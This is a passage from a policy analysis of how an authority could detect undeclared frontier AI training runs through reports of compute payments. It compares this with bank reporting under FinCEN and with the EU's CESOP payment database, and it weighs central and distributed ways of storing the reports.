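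The speed test can be roughly converted into a spending test. The $140 million in the example, spread over three or four years, is $35 million to $47 million a year. An owner that spends more than this on compute could finish such a run fast enough to matter. Price changes and prepayments would distort this test too.

The threshold for reporting a payment would also have to be low, for the same reason that C is low in the first algorithm. An authority trying to catch whole runs might require reports of payments above $84 million, the figure calculated earlier from the cheapest rental price and good utilisation. All twenty payments would fall below that threshold. To catch parts as small as a hundredth of a run, the authority would need reports of payments above about $840,000. Those reports would include all twenty payments, but also many from customers who had nothing to do with frontier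 training.

### Why the spending may remain visible

Detection methods that rely on data exchange are weaker when training needs little communication between sites. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their second algorithm could fail if parallel workloads exchanged almost no data, though they doubt that such training will work at frontier scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think recent advances have made it significantly more feasible to divide a run among providers, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try. They expect such a run to be hard to detect unless providers share information.

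Training with less communication between sites does not reduce the total spent on compute. Kryś and colleagues point out that it changes how developers can use compute but does not mean that they need less of it. It may even cost more. In simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about three times as much when spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections as when it was in one place. If the same ratio applied to the rentals in the example, the developer would pay $420 million, in sixty payments of $7 million instead of twenty. The ratio could be quite different for rented chips in large data centres.

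Rahman considers financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to finding distributed training. Under the strict limits of a proposed treaty, the hardware to train a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million, and the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion dollars. Rahman argues that private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases of this size, and that an authority could audit organisations it suspected of making them.

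This is a good reason to expect a financial trail, but the authority needs a suspect before it can conduct an audit. If many companies make the purchases, the authority still has to connect those purchases before it can see how large the total is. Rahman reasonably compares the task to detecting structured bank transactions, but offers no trial showing that this kind of detection works for compute.

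Divided training runs may become harder to detect as training becomes more efficient. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP with about 3.7 × 10^24, less than a single $7 million payment buys in the example. Seferis and Fist would keep the same detection algorithms and revise the thresholds at regular intervals. Each time the thresholds were lowered, more ordinary customers would exceed the level at which the authority starts asking questions.

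## How many reports would lead to a real case?

A low threshold brings in many reports, most of them about honest customers. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972, so their experience gives some idea of how many such reports investigators can use. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million of these currency-transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

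### What investigators do with the reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's online portal to access about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million currency reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). GAO counted a report as accessed if an agency opened, downloaded or exported it. This can overstate use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. It can also understate use, because the portal's search results show some of a report's contents without logging a view.

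The 5.4 per cent also excludes searches that several large agencies ran on copies of the reports in their own systems. Including those searches, GAO found that agencies had accessed less than 3 per cent of the 167 million reports during 2023. That figure covers one year of searching, so the share for the whole decade is probably somewhat above 5.4 per cent, but GAO did not have the data to calculate it.

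Suspicious-activity reports are fewer, and investigators tend to find them more relevant. The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) told FinCEN in a June letter that 4 per cent of these reports lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. That figure comes from a 2018 study by a bank industry group, which has an interest in showing that banks file too many reports. It also doesn't count reports that investigators learn from without contacting anyone.

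Both percentages look very low compared with what the agencies say. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60 per cent replied. It estimated that 96 per cent of these agencies had used currency reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 per cent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. These findings are compatible because investigators search the reports for a suspect's name, so they can search constantly even though most reports never match anyone. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025.

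Figures from the criminal investigators of the IRS, the US tax authority, show how much the usefulness of reports depends on already having a suspect's name. In fiscal 2025, the main subject of 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened appeared in at least one report. According to the IRS, only 11.7 per cent of investigations originated from a report. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes much of the reporting system, counts 275 such investigations. If that count is for the same year, the IRS opened one investigation for roughly every 20,000 suspicious-activity reports that FinCEN received, and one for every 850,000 currency reports. Other agencies also open cases from the reports, but few of them keep track.

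The IRS usually starts with a name, so this record suggests that reports of compute payments would be more useful for checking a known developer's declaration than for finding a developer who has declared nothing.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has measured results in money instead of cases. Its report *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimates that authorities in the EU froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1 per cent. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) quotes a more recent confiscation rate of about 2 per cent. Neither number measures how often reports expose a crime, since the police can identify a money launderer and still fail to recover the money. Similarly, if an authority identified a covert training run a month after it ended, the developer would already have the model.

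### Five covert runs among 50,000 customers

Suppose compute providers report 50,000 customers to an authority, and five of those customers are carrying out covert training runs. The authority tests every customer's payments with a method that flags 90 per cent of covert runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers. All these numbers are invented.

On average, the test flags 4.5 of the five covert runs and about 500 of the 49,995 honest customers (1 per cent). An investigator who opens a flagged file therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a covert run. The chance is so low because the base rate, the share of customers carrying out covert runs, is only one in 10,000.

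Making the test more sensitive would hardly help. A test that flagged every covert run would add half a case to the list on average and leave the 500 false alarms in place. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would remove 450 of them.

The test in the example could also miss real runs. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of flagging each of the five, there is a 41 per cent chance that it misses at least one. Banks miss cases too. In a rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN acknowledged that an institution can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Nobody knows how many cases banks miss, because there is no full list of the crimes.

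### Reporting too much to be safe

A bank risks a large penalty if it fails to report a money launderer, but reporting an honest customer mostly just creates more paperwork. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. Banks therefore file defensive reports to protect themselves rather than because they think a crime has taken place. The Cato Institute notes that the most common reasons for filing a suspicious-activity report are that the bank was unsure where a customer's money came from, or that a transaction fell below the $10,000 threshold.

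Compute providers would have the same incentive if the law punished them only for missed reports. In the example, suppose that fear of a fine leads them to flag 10 per cent of honest customers instead of 1 per cent, and raises the share of covert runs they flag from 90 to 95 per cent. The authority would then receive about 4,500 more false alarms and, on average, 0.25 more reports of real cases.

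Cloud companies would also be new to filing such reports. The Egmont Group (2026) found that defensive or poor-quality reports make it harder for financial-intelligence units to produce intelligence that anyone can act on. It singled out reports from businesses outside finance, which would include cloud companies.

A duty to report every rental above a fixed capacity avoids much of this, because the provider does not have to make and defend a judgement about who looks suspicious. The authority has to make that judgement instead. It may do so better than a provider, since it can see the customers of all the providers and the list of declared runs.

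### A short list or a low threshold

Raising the reporting threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms. If a higher threshold reduces the reported customers to 2,000 but still covers all five covert runs, the same test flags 4.5 of the runs on average and only about 20 honest customers, so nearly one flag in five is a real case. To get a list this short from 50,000 customers, the authority would need a test that wrongly flagged only 0.04 per cent of them.

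However, a developer can stay below a high threshold by splitting its training run across several accounts. Suppose three of the five developers do this.

| Reporting threshold | Customers reported | Covert runs in the reports | Runs flagged | False alarms | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 500 | 0.5 |
| High, no run divided | 2,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| High, three runs divided | 2,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 20 | 3.2 |

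*Invented figures. The test flags 90 per cent of the covert runs in the reports and 1 per cent of honest customers.*

In the last row, investigators have a manageable list, but the developers who tried hardest to hide are not on it. The first row is also optimistic, because it assumes the test works as well on divided runs as on whole ones.

US officials face a similar choice with reports of cash transactions. GAO calculated that raising the reporting threshold to $20,000 would have cut filings in 2023 by 65 per cent, and that raising it to about $73,000, to adjust for inflation since 1972, would have cut them by at least 90 per cent. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed. But 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

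Some evidence supports them. In nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a currency report for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. The IRS might still have opened those cases without these reports, because many of the same people probably appeared in others. About 90 per cent of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicious-activity reports instead of currency reports, though some said this would have been less efficient.

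US policymakers favour fewer reports. CU Times (2025) describes a House bill that would raise the currency threshold to $30,000 and the suspicious activity threshold from $5,000 to $10,000. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing the requirements. Two months later, FinCEN withdrew a plan to collect information on much smaller cross-border transfers (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). Supporters of a compute scheme with a low threshold would be asking Congress for the kind of reporting it is trying to reduce in banking.

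An authority could avoid part of the trade-off by using two thresholds. Providers would report every customer above the low threshold, and the authority would add up the payments by beneficial owner and test only the owners whose totals passed the high one. Seferis and Fist similarly screen for possible parts of a run before adding them together. If the authority linked all the accounts correctly, its results would be close to the second row of the table, with all five runs flagged and only a few more than 20 false alarms.

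Poor grouping could make things worse, though. Some currency reports combine many parties, and one bank told GAO of reports with more than 750. In 2023, agencies accessed 52 per cent of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 per cent of those that named five or fewer. This may be because long reports contain more names for a search to match, not because they are better. Some officials said that long reports produced false matches and could combine unrelated transactions, which made the money harder to follow. A report that wrongly attributed twenty companies' rentals to one investor would cause the same problems.

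Two thresholds also wouldn't reduce the amount of data, because the authority would still need access to the records of all 50,000 customers to find the 2,000 owners worth testing.

### Where banking is a poor guide

A compute authority could check all five hundred false alarms. If each check takes two analysts a week, the whole list would take 1,000 analyst-weeks, or a year's work for about 22 people. The shorter list of 25 would take one analyst about a year. Nobody could check 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports this way. Large compute customers are also easier to check than most bank customers, because they are usually companies with contracts and staff, and their provider knows which machines they used. Many could clear themselves quickly by showing that they had declared the run or were serving a finished model.

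Filing should cost little too. FinCEN's estimates imply that a currency report costs the filer about $3.40, while some banks and credit unions told GAO that each one costs them between $10 and $81. Even at $81, reports on 50,000 customers would cost about $4 million. A compute report would take more work than a currency report, but identity checks and investigations would surely be the main expense.

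Banking has a large advantage because investigators have seen many real cases of money laundering. In fiscal 2025, courts convicted 2,795 subjects of FBI investigations whom the bureau had tied to reports. Cases like these show analysts what to look for, and banks can test their software on them. But the feedback is incomplete. Only about 13 per cent of the agencies in GAO's survey tracked their use of currency reports. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) also describes limited feedback from the police to intelligence units and from those units to banks.

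No comparable set of known covert training runs exists. The 90 per cent and 1 per cent in the example are therefore assumptions, and an authority couldn't replace them with measured rates just by collecting payment reports. It could check whether its test identifies declared runs, but the developers of those runs had no reason to disguise their payments.

The authority could also plant invented records of covert runs among the real reports and see how many the analysts find. A small trial would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the analysts found all five planted runs, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If they found 18 of 20, it could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The exercise would also test only the tricks the authority's staff had thought of.

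Even with a good test of payments, an inspector would still have to confirm whether a report was a real case. Li and colleagues stress that transaction data alone can't establish a financial crime. Rapid transfers or money of unclear origin are not illegal in themselves, so investigators have to connect them to an underlying offence such as tax evasion or drug trafficking.

### Would reporting deter covert training?

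A reporting rule could also deter developers from starting a covert run. No published study has measured this effect for compute payments, and the evidence from banking is thin. Li and colleagues consider banking's reporting system reasonably effective at deterring financial crime and point to successful prosecutions. But prosecutions are evidence of detection rather than deterrence, because the people prosecuted were not deterred.

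GAO's interviews provide slightly better evidence. Officials at most of the agencies interviewed said that criminals know about currency reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, and many added that these changes expose the criminals in other ways. In fiscal 2023, institutions filed more than 575,000 suspicious-activity reports about customers who appeared to be avoiding the currency threshold. The rule therefore affects how people handle their cash, but this doesn't show that it reduces crime, because a criminal who divides a deposit to avoid a report is still trying to launder the money.

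A reporting rule can also deter honest customers. Bank representatives told GAO that some people cancel or split up large transactions because they are uncomfortable giving personal information. Honest compute customers might react by renting abroad or buying their own chips.

How much a rule deters should depend on both the penalty and the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer expects to gain $50 million by keeping a run secret. If the chance of a fine is 90 per cent, the fine has to exceed about $56 million to make secrecy unprofitable on average. But after the test flags a customer, the authority must still inspect it and prove the case. If the test flags 90 per cent of covert runs, the authority inspects half of the flagged customers, and it can prove four-fifths of the real cases it inspects, the chance of a fine is 36 per cent and the fine has to exceed about $139 million. The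 EU's maximum of €15 million for a startup without revenue would be far too low.

Deterrence is likely to work better against undeclared training runs than against money laundering, because a developer can usually make its run legal by declaring it, an option a launderer doesn't have. If declaring is confidential and takes little money or effort, a fairly small risk of being caught might persuade most developers to declare, though not one that is training in defiance of a ban or hiding from its own government. The authority would see some of this effect as a rise in declarations after the rule began.

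A year in which the authority found no covert runs would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody had tried, or that the test had missed everyone who did. Randomly inspecting customers whom the test had not flagged would barely help to tell the difference. In the example with 50,000 customers, inspecting 500 of them would give the authority only about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a run that the test had missed.

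## What did the EU find when it compared distributed and central storage of payment data?

CESOP, the EU's Central Electronic System of Payment information, is a database for finding VAT fraud. Banks and other payment companies supply its records of cross-border payments. Before the EU built it, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) compared a central database with a distributed system and estimated the cost of each. The EU's choice between the two is the closest documented case to the one a compute authority would face.

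VAT is a tax on sales, and an online seller generally owes it to the country where the buyer lives. A seller based abroad can avoid the tax by never registering there. In 2018, a tax authority could ask other countries, and sometimes payment companies, about a seller it already suspected, but data-protection and due-process rules kept it from asking about everyone. Opening parcels was not a practical way to find new suspects, because about 115 million small consignments entered the EU in 2013 and checking even 1 per cent would have meant opening more than a million. A regulator looking for undeclared training runs would have the same problem of finding developers it did not already suspect.

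Twelve national tax authorities were already collecting data from payment companies in their own countries. In Finland, payment data was key to starting about 300 audits between 2015 and 2017. These audits found more than €29 million in unpaid VAT, about 80 per cent of it in 2016, and the Finnish system cost about €100,000 a year to run. This is good evidence that payment data can expose hidden sellers. But Finland used a national database, so its results did not show how the EU should combine the records of 28 countries.

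### How the two designs would have worked

The two designs differed only after the data reached national databases. In both, payment companies would keep records of cross-border payments for two years and send them every quarter to the tax authority of the country where the companies were established. That authority would store the records in a national database for up to ten years.

In the distributed design, an electronic interface would connect the national databases. Only officials in Eurofisc, the EU's network of national specialists in VAT fraud, could use it. An official would enter a seller's identity, and another country's database would return that seller's payments almost immediately. The official would see only payments to or from their own country, and each country would analyse the results by itself.

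In the central design, the national authorities would also upload their records to a single repository run by the Commission. Its software would group the payments by seller, identify payments reported by two companies, and correct formatting errors. It would also pick out sellers that matched warning signs chosen by Eurofisc, such as very frequent payments. Officials from all the countries would then analyse the results together. The repository would erase its copy after two years.

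Suppose a seller outside the EU receives €300,000 a year from customers in each of four EU countries. In the distributed design, each country's authority would find €300,000 of payments in its own database. A French official could search the German database for the seller, but only for payments involving France, so no single search would show the full €1.2 million. The central repository would add up the payments automatically, even if nobody suspected the seller yet.

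The distributed design was therefore quite weak. It offered a search by name but could not automatically calculate a seller's total across countries or alert one country to evidence held by another. The comparison gives good reasons to prefer a central repository to this design, but it did not test a distributed system that could calculate totals across countries.

### What the Commission expected

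| | Distributed system | Central repository |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of setting it up | €290 million | €221 million |
| Running costs over five years | €550 million | €429 million |
| Reduction in fraud by EU sellers | Sizeable | Strong |
| Reduction in fraud by non-EU sellers | Limited to sizeable | Sizeable |

*Forecasts from 2018. The fraud ratings assume that countries outside the EU cooperate.*

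Over the first five years, the central repository would cost €650 million, 23 per cent less than the €840 million for the distributed system. Most of the saving would come from doing work once instead of 28 times, because in a distributed system every country would have to pay for its own data cleaning, training and hardware. A central repository would cost each country less, but it would raise the Commission's set-up costs from €1.8 million to €11.8 million.

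The Commission extrapolated these rough figures from the cost of an existing customs database, without a feasibility study, and left out the staff who would analyse the data. It did not consider the difference between the designs very significant.

The forecasts for fraud were even rougher, because the Commission did not have time to model the effects numerically and instead gave each option a rating. The central repository scored higher because officials could pool their data and analyse it together. If countries outside the EU refused to cooperate, however, the two designs received the same rating, and the effect on non-EU sellers became uncertain for both.

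The Commission gave the two designs the same score on data protection. It accepted that a central repository might attract intruders, but said they could also attack a distributed system and that the EU already ran other central databases of personal data. It planned to encrypt the exchanges, limit access to Eurofisc officials, log every use, and keep the repository off the public internet. It concluded that neither design would put people's data at greater risk of a breach.

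That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. An intruder in the central repository could steal every country's records, rather than just the one country's records held in a national database. The central design also kept all the national databases, so it added a target without removing any. The Commission's data-protection assessment did not estimate how likely a breach was or how much harm it would do.

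The Commission chose the central repository because it expected lower costs, more consistent data and a clearer view of each seller's sales across the EU. Tax authorities and payment companies had also said they preferred a central system. The clearer view is the strongest of these reasons because it follows from how the two designs worked rather than from a forecast.

### The system the EU built

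The Council of the EU adopted the laws needed for CESOP in February 2020, and the system began operating in January 2024. KPMG in Cyprus' *Compulsory Transmission & Exchange Of Cross-border Payment Data To Fight VAT Fraud* (2022) lists banks, post-office giro institutions, electronic-money companies and other payment institutions among those that must report. An online marketplace also counts as a payment company if it collects customers' money in its own name before passing it on to sellers. Reports are due by the end of the month after each quarter.

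A payment company has to report on a seller, or any other recipient, who receives more than 25 cross-border payments through it in a quarter. The Commission based this number on an average online order of €95. A hundred such orders a year, or 25 a quarter, come to almost €10,000, the level at which EU rules can make a seller liable for VAT in other member states. The Commission had considered a threshold of €10,000, but thought fraudsters could avoid it too easily by using several accounts. But they can avoid the limit on the number of payments in the same way. A seller who receives 20 payments a quarter through each of three companies stays below the limit at each one, despite receiving 60 in total.

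*CESOP The use of payment data to fight VAT e-commerce fraud* (2026), a Commission presentation to an OECD tax forum, lists what the reports contain:

- the recipient's name, address and account number, and its VAT or tax number if available;
- the date, time, amount and currency of each payment;
- the country it came from, and the payment method;
- a reference number for the payment, if there is one;
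- whether a card payment began at the seller's physical premises;
- any refunds.

The reports leave out the payer's identity. The Commission was thinking of payers as consumers, whom it did not suspect of fraud. To work out what a seller owes, all that tax officials need to know about the payer is which country the payment came from. Leaving out names also prevents officials from using CESOP to study people's shopping habits.

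The retention periods above come from the Commission's 2018 proposal, which predates the Council's adoption of the law. Under the same proposal, Commission staff could enter the system only to maintain and develop it. Anti-fraud experts from the 27 current member states search and analyse the records through Eurofisc.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU tackles VAT fraud costing billions with new rules on data sharing*, member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to give the European Public Prosecutor's Office and the EU's anti-fraud office more direct access to VAT data in Eurofisc. If that access covers CESOP, criminal investigators will be able to use records that the EU began collecting for tax officials.

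CESOP adds up each seller's payments, compares them with other EU databases, including VAT registrations and customs records, and lists the sellers that look risky. Eurofisc's experts decide which sellers deserve an investigation. A compute authority could use a similar process, with a list of declared training runs in place of the VAT registrations.

### Results since January 2024

CESOP handles far more data than a compute authority would need to. The EU had about 7 billion cross-border payments in 2016, according to central-bank statistics that the Commission cited, although CESOP covers only some types of payment. About 1,700 payment companies now report to it.

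*Early insights and experience of CESOP payment data analysis* (Melasniemi, 2026), a presentation from the Finnish tax administration, dates the first submissions to May 2024, covering January to March of that year. Investigators did not have the full data until the first quarter of 2025, about a year after the system opened. The European Commission's *Fiscalis programme Annual Progress Report 2024* (2025) cites CESOP's "full operationality" as an achievement of 2024, which may well be true of the software, but investigators were still waiting for usable data.

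Part of the problem was that some reports were incomplete or wrong, and officials had trouble telling which records belonged to the same seller. The Commission has been building a catalogue of recipients to solve this, but it was still cleaning the data in January 2026. The Danish tax authority, Skat, says payment companies now have a checklist of the main errors found in the database. In 2018, the Commission expected software to correct formatting errors in the data and learn from earlier ones. Software like that cannot fill in missing information, such as an address that a company never reported.

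Melasniemi reports that CESOP has exposed cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and has made it faster to find sellers who had not registered or under-reported their sales. In one audit of a company selling digital services, officials spent more than 18 months sending requests to other countries and never received enough data. CESOP gives Eurofisc officials immediate access to the data that audit required.

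These results are encouraging, but the presentation doesn't include the number of cases or the amount of tax recovered. The digital-services case also began with a known suspect. The newly discovered sellers are more relevant to a regulator trying to find undeclared training runs, but Melasniemi describes them only in general terms.

The European Commission's *Fiscalis programme Annual Progress Report 2025* (2026) gives a much larger figure, crediting Eurofisc with identifying €13.8 billion of suspicious transactions in 2024. CESOP can have contributed little of this, because the total covers the whole network and investigators did not receive the full CESOP data until 2025. The figure also measures suspicious transactions, not proven fraud or recovered tax.

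The EU never built the distributed system, so nobody knows how much fraud it would have found. Even if CESOP found a lot of fraud, that would not prove that central storage was the better choice.

Payment companies have saved less than they could have. In 2018, the Commission expected a single format and interface to reduce their costs, but they still have to report separately in every country where they provide payment services. About 350 companies report in two or more countries. The European Commission's *CESOP simplification*, a summary of surveys from August 2025, estimates that these companies would save €40 million a year, or about €114,000 each, if they could report only to their home country. The change would cost them a one-off total of €30 million, and national authorities would together pay about €1.5 million more a year.

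Banks mostly prefer the present arrangement, and some governments worry that the change would lose them information that their national systems use. The estimate is an extrapolation from a survey that only 137 payment companies answered. It still suggests that a large part of the reporting cost depends on how many authorities a company has to deal with, and a central database does not automatically reduce that number.

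### Could the payment companies have kept the records?

PayTechLaw's *Open CESOP*, a commentary on the Commission's proposal, asks why it was not enough for payment companies to store the data themselves. It also objects that a plan to fight online shopping fraud would collect data on payments between businesses, between private individuals and by card in physical shops. The Commission planned to collect them all because a payment record does not reliably show which kind of transaction it is. The upper house of the German parliament also doubted whether the plan was proportionate, and feared that the data would become unmanageable. The EU's data-protection supervisor, by contrast, let the proposal through.

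The Commission had already considered letting tax officials search the companies' own databases. It rejected this as disproportionate because officials would have seen payers' names and details of domestic payments, neither of which they needed. This is a fair argument against unrestricted access, but it does not fully answer PayTechLaw, because the companies could have kept all the data themselves and released only the relevant fields when an official asked.

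A payment company can look up a seller whom an official names, but according to the Commission's account of the original problem, officials wanted payment data because they did not know whom to name. Each company also sees only the payments it handles, so someone has to combine the companies' records, or at least their totals, to find a seller who uses several of them.

The complaint about irrelevant data is harder to dismiss, because a wholesaler with 30 foreign business customers would pass the 25-payment threshold just as an online shop would. The threshold should still exclude most private transfers, and the reports cover only cross-border payments and omit the payer. CESOP also records whether a card payment began at the seller's premises, so analysts can set those payments aside, but only after the database has collected them.

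PayTechLaw also points out that the threshold applies to each payment company separately, including the buyers' companies. Suppose 40 French customers each pay the same foreign seller once in a quarter. If they all use one bank, it has to report the payments, but if they are split evenly among four banks, each bank handles ten payments and none has to report. The chance that the seller appears in CESOP therefore depends partly on how concentrated the banking market is in the buyers' country.

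### What carries over to compute

A compute authority would also have to match payments across borders. A developer could rent chips in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil, leaving part of the evidence in each country, just as the seller in the earlier example left €300,000 in each of four databases. Experience with CESOP suggests that linking the records will be difficult, because officials struggled to identify sellers uniquely even though the reports included names and account numbers. A developer hiding behind several companies would use a different name and account for each one.

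The main difference is that officials use CESOP to find sellers, while a compute authority would be looking for buyers. Suppose the young company from the earlier sections is French and pays an Irish cloud provider in three large transfers. CESOP would probably contain the amounts, the dates, the provider's name and the payer's country, but it would not contain the company's name. An official might notice the unusually large transfers, but would have to ask the provider or a bank who had sent them.

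A compute scheme would therefore have to collect the information that CESOP leaves out. Privacy is a weaker reason to leave it out here, because customers who spend millions on chips are usually companies rather than shoppers. But reports that identify the companies' owners would still contain personal data.

A threshold based on the number of payments would also be useless for finding these customers. The young company made only three payments, and even the divided run in the earlier example involved only twenty. A compute authority would need a threshold based on the amount paid or the capacity rented. It would have far fewer payments to process than CESOP, so cleaning the data centrally would save it less than the EU expected to save. CESOP's cost estimates are therefore a poor guide to which design would be cheaper for compute.

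The Commission also left cryptocurrencies out of its 2018 plan, partly because shoppers rarely used them for these purchases. A developer trying to hide a large compute rental would have more reason to use them, if it could find a cloud provider that accepted them.

CESOP's timetable would also be too slow. A ninety-day training run that began on 1 January would end around 31 March, a month before the payment company's report was due.

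## How would each way of storing the reports work for compute payments?

Suppose an authority wants to know whether any beneficial owner has bought more than 10^26 FLOP across all providers in the past 18 months. Seferis and Fist expect that to be the longest a developer would spend training a frontier model. One investor controls three companies, and each rents H100s from a different provider. The rentals yield 40, 35 and 30 units of compute (one unit is 10^24 FLOP). The total of 105 units is just over the threshold of 100 and costs nearly $150 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

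Each provider has sold the investor less than half the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody adds up billing records across companies.

To combine the records, the authority could question the providers when it needs to, copy everything into one database, keep a central index of pseudonyms and totals, or have the providers calculate the answer together on encrypted data. All four methods work only if the providers have identified the investor correctly. If the company that rents 30 units names a false owner, the authority will count only 75 units with any of them and miss the case.

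The query counts all the compute an owner has bought, so it works even if customers disguise their training as something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* warns that such disguises could defeat Seferis and Fist's method. The authority would still have to compare the results with its list of declared training runs and rule out owners who were only running finished models.

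### Asking the providers

In the simplest arrangement, each provider keeps its own records. If the authority already suspects the investor, it sends the name to all three providers, receives the answers 40, 35 and 30, and adds them up, learning nothing about anyone else.

If the authority doesn't have a name, passing the query on won't help, because each provider would check its own customers against the threshold and truthfully answer no. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most of their measurements to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but none of these three providers would have such grounds.

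However, an owner who has bought more than 100 units from three providers must have bought more than 33 from at least one of them, so the authority can ask each provider to name every owner above 33 units. Two providers would name the investor, and the authority could then ask the third about that name. No published proposal for compute appears to include this two-stage search, but it needs no new technology. It would have been more useful than the distributed system that the EU considered for VAT, which only let officials look up sellers by name.

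The search becomes more intrusive as the number of providers grows. With ten providers, the authority would have to ask for the name of every owner above 10 units at any provider. About 530 H100s running for 18 months would reach that level, so the authority would receive the names of many ordinary customers.

It is also slow. If providers have two weeks to answer each question, the two stages take a month. The authority can easily notice when a provider doesn't answer, and it can still use the other answers. Lies are harder to catch because the authority has no earlier report to compare with the answer. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Spot checks and whistleblowers could help expose such reports.

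Even an honest provider can do harm once it knows whom the authority suspects. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in banking, where a bank might accidentally tip off a suspect or close the account before investigators have enough evidence. The bank would also learn the names of suspects who aren't its customers. A compute provider would have a commercial reason to warn the investor, whose 40 units bring in about $56 million.

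### Searching for a name without revealing it

The authority can hide its list of suspects from the provider by using private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Li and colleagues explain a version that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct answer.

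Suppose the authority suspects customers 3 and 7, and a provider has customers 5 and 7:

1. The authority writes a formula that equals zero only for its suspects: f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7) = x² − 10x + 21.
2. It encrypts the coefficients 1, −10 and 21 and sends them to the provider, which cannot read them.
3. For each customer number d, the provider picks a random number r and calculates r × f(d) + d in encrypted form.
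4. The authority decrypts the results. Customer 7 gives r × 0 + 7 = 7, which is on its list. Customer 5, with r = 6, gives 6 × (−4) + 5 = −19, which is not.

Real systems use numbers so large that a result like −19 looks random and reveals nothing about customer 5. The provider learns how many suspects are on the list, but not who they are or whether any matched.

This solves the problem of tip-offs, but it is still a search by name. It also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, and the provider could leave a customer out. Li and colleagues warn that someone who repeats the search often enough can recover the other party's entire dataset. The authority could therefore cheat by entering every company in the national register as a "suspect" to obtain the provider's full customer list. An independent body would need to limit how many names the authority could search for and how often.

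### One central database

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes something close to a central database. Twice a year, cloud providers would report each customer's total FLOP to BIS or accredited private auditors, with billing and utilisation records as support. The proposal is meant to enforce possible limits on sales of computing by foreign cloud companies, so it might cover only large customers in high-risk countries. A search for covert training would need similar reports on large customers in all countries.

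If all the reports went into one database and used the same identifier for each beneficial owner, a computer could add up every owner's purchases over the past 18 months and list the owners whose totals exceeded 100 units, all in seconds. The investor would be on the list even if nobody had suspected them. If the reports went to several auditors instead, each might see only one of the three rentals. Avellar and Grunewald also expect customers to split their work among providers, and suggest a platform on which cloud companies could share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

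As with CESOP, even a fast answer can come too late, because half-yearly reports could arrive months after a ninety-day run ended. Monthly reports would reduce the delay. For this query, the authority could also delete records after 18 months.

A central database makes false reports easier to notice. Suppose a provider owns 20,000 H100s, which could supply about 263 million chip-hours in 18 months. If it reports a total of 180 million chip-hours across all its customers, the authority can ask about the other 83 million, enough for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Some chips will have been idle or broken, so the gap alone would not prove that the reports were false. Avellar and Grunewald accept that companies could falsify their records, and rate these audits as moderately effective, based on judgement rather than a test.

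The drawback of this visibility is that anyone with full access can see how much computing each company rents and from whom. An official could tell a developer that a rival has tripled its order. Intelligence services might also want the data. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and to US orders in 2022 for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

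Encrypting the database does not necessarily prevent misuse. Li and colleagues describe a Dutch project, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, in which five banks pooled transactions from business accounts in a central database. The database was encrypted, and staff could view sensitive information only when they suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Encryption protects the records from a thief without the key, but whoever decides what counts as suspicious can still open them.

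### A central index of pseudonyms

A central index could hold much less. For each customer, it would contain a pseudonym, the provider, the month and the amount of compute, while names, contracts and payments stayed with the providers. The investor might appear as "K7Q2", with entries of 40, 35 and 30 units from three providers. The index would add these up and flag K7Q2, and the authority would ask the providers who K7Q2 was. The authority could find an unknown owner as easily as with a central database, but would need a few more days to get the name.

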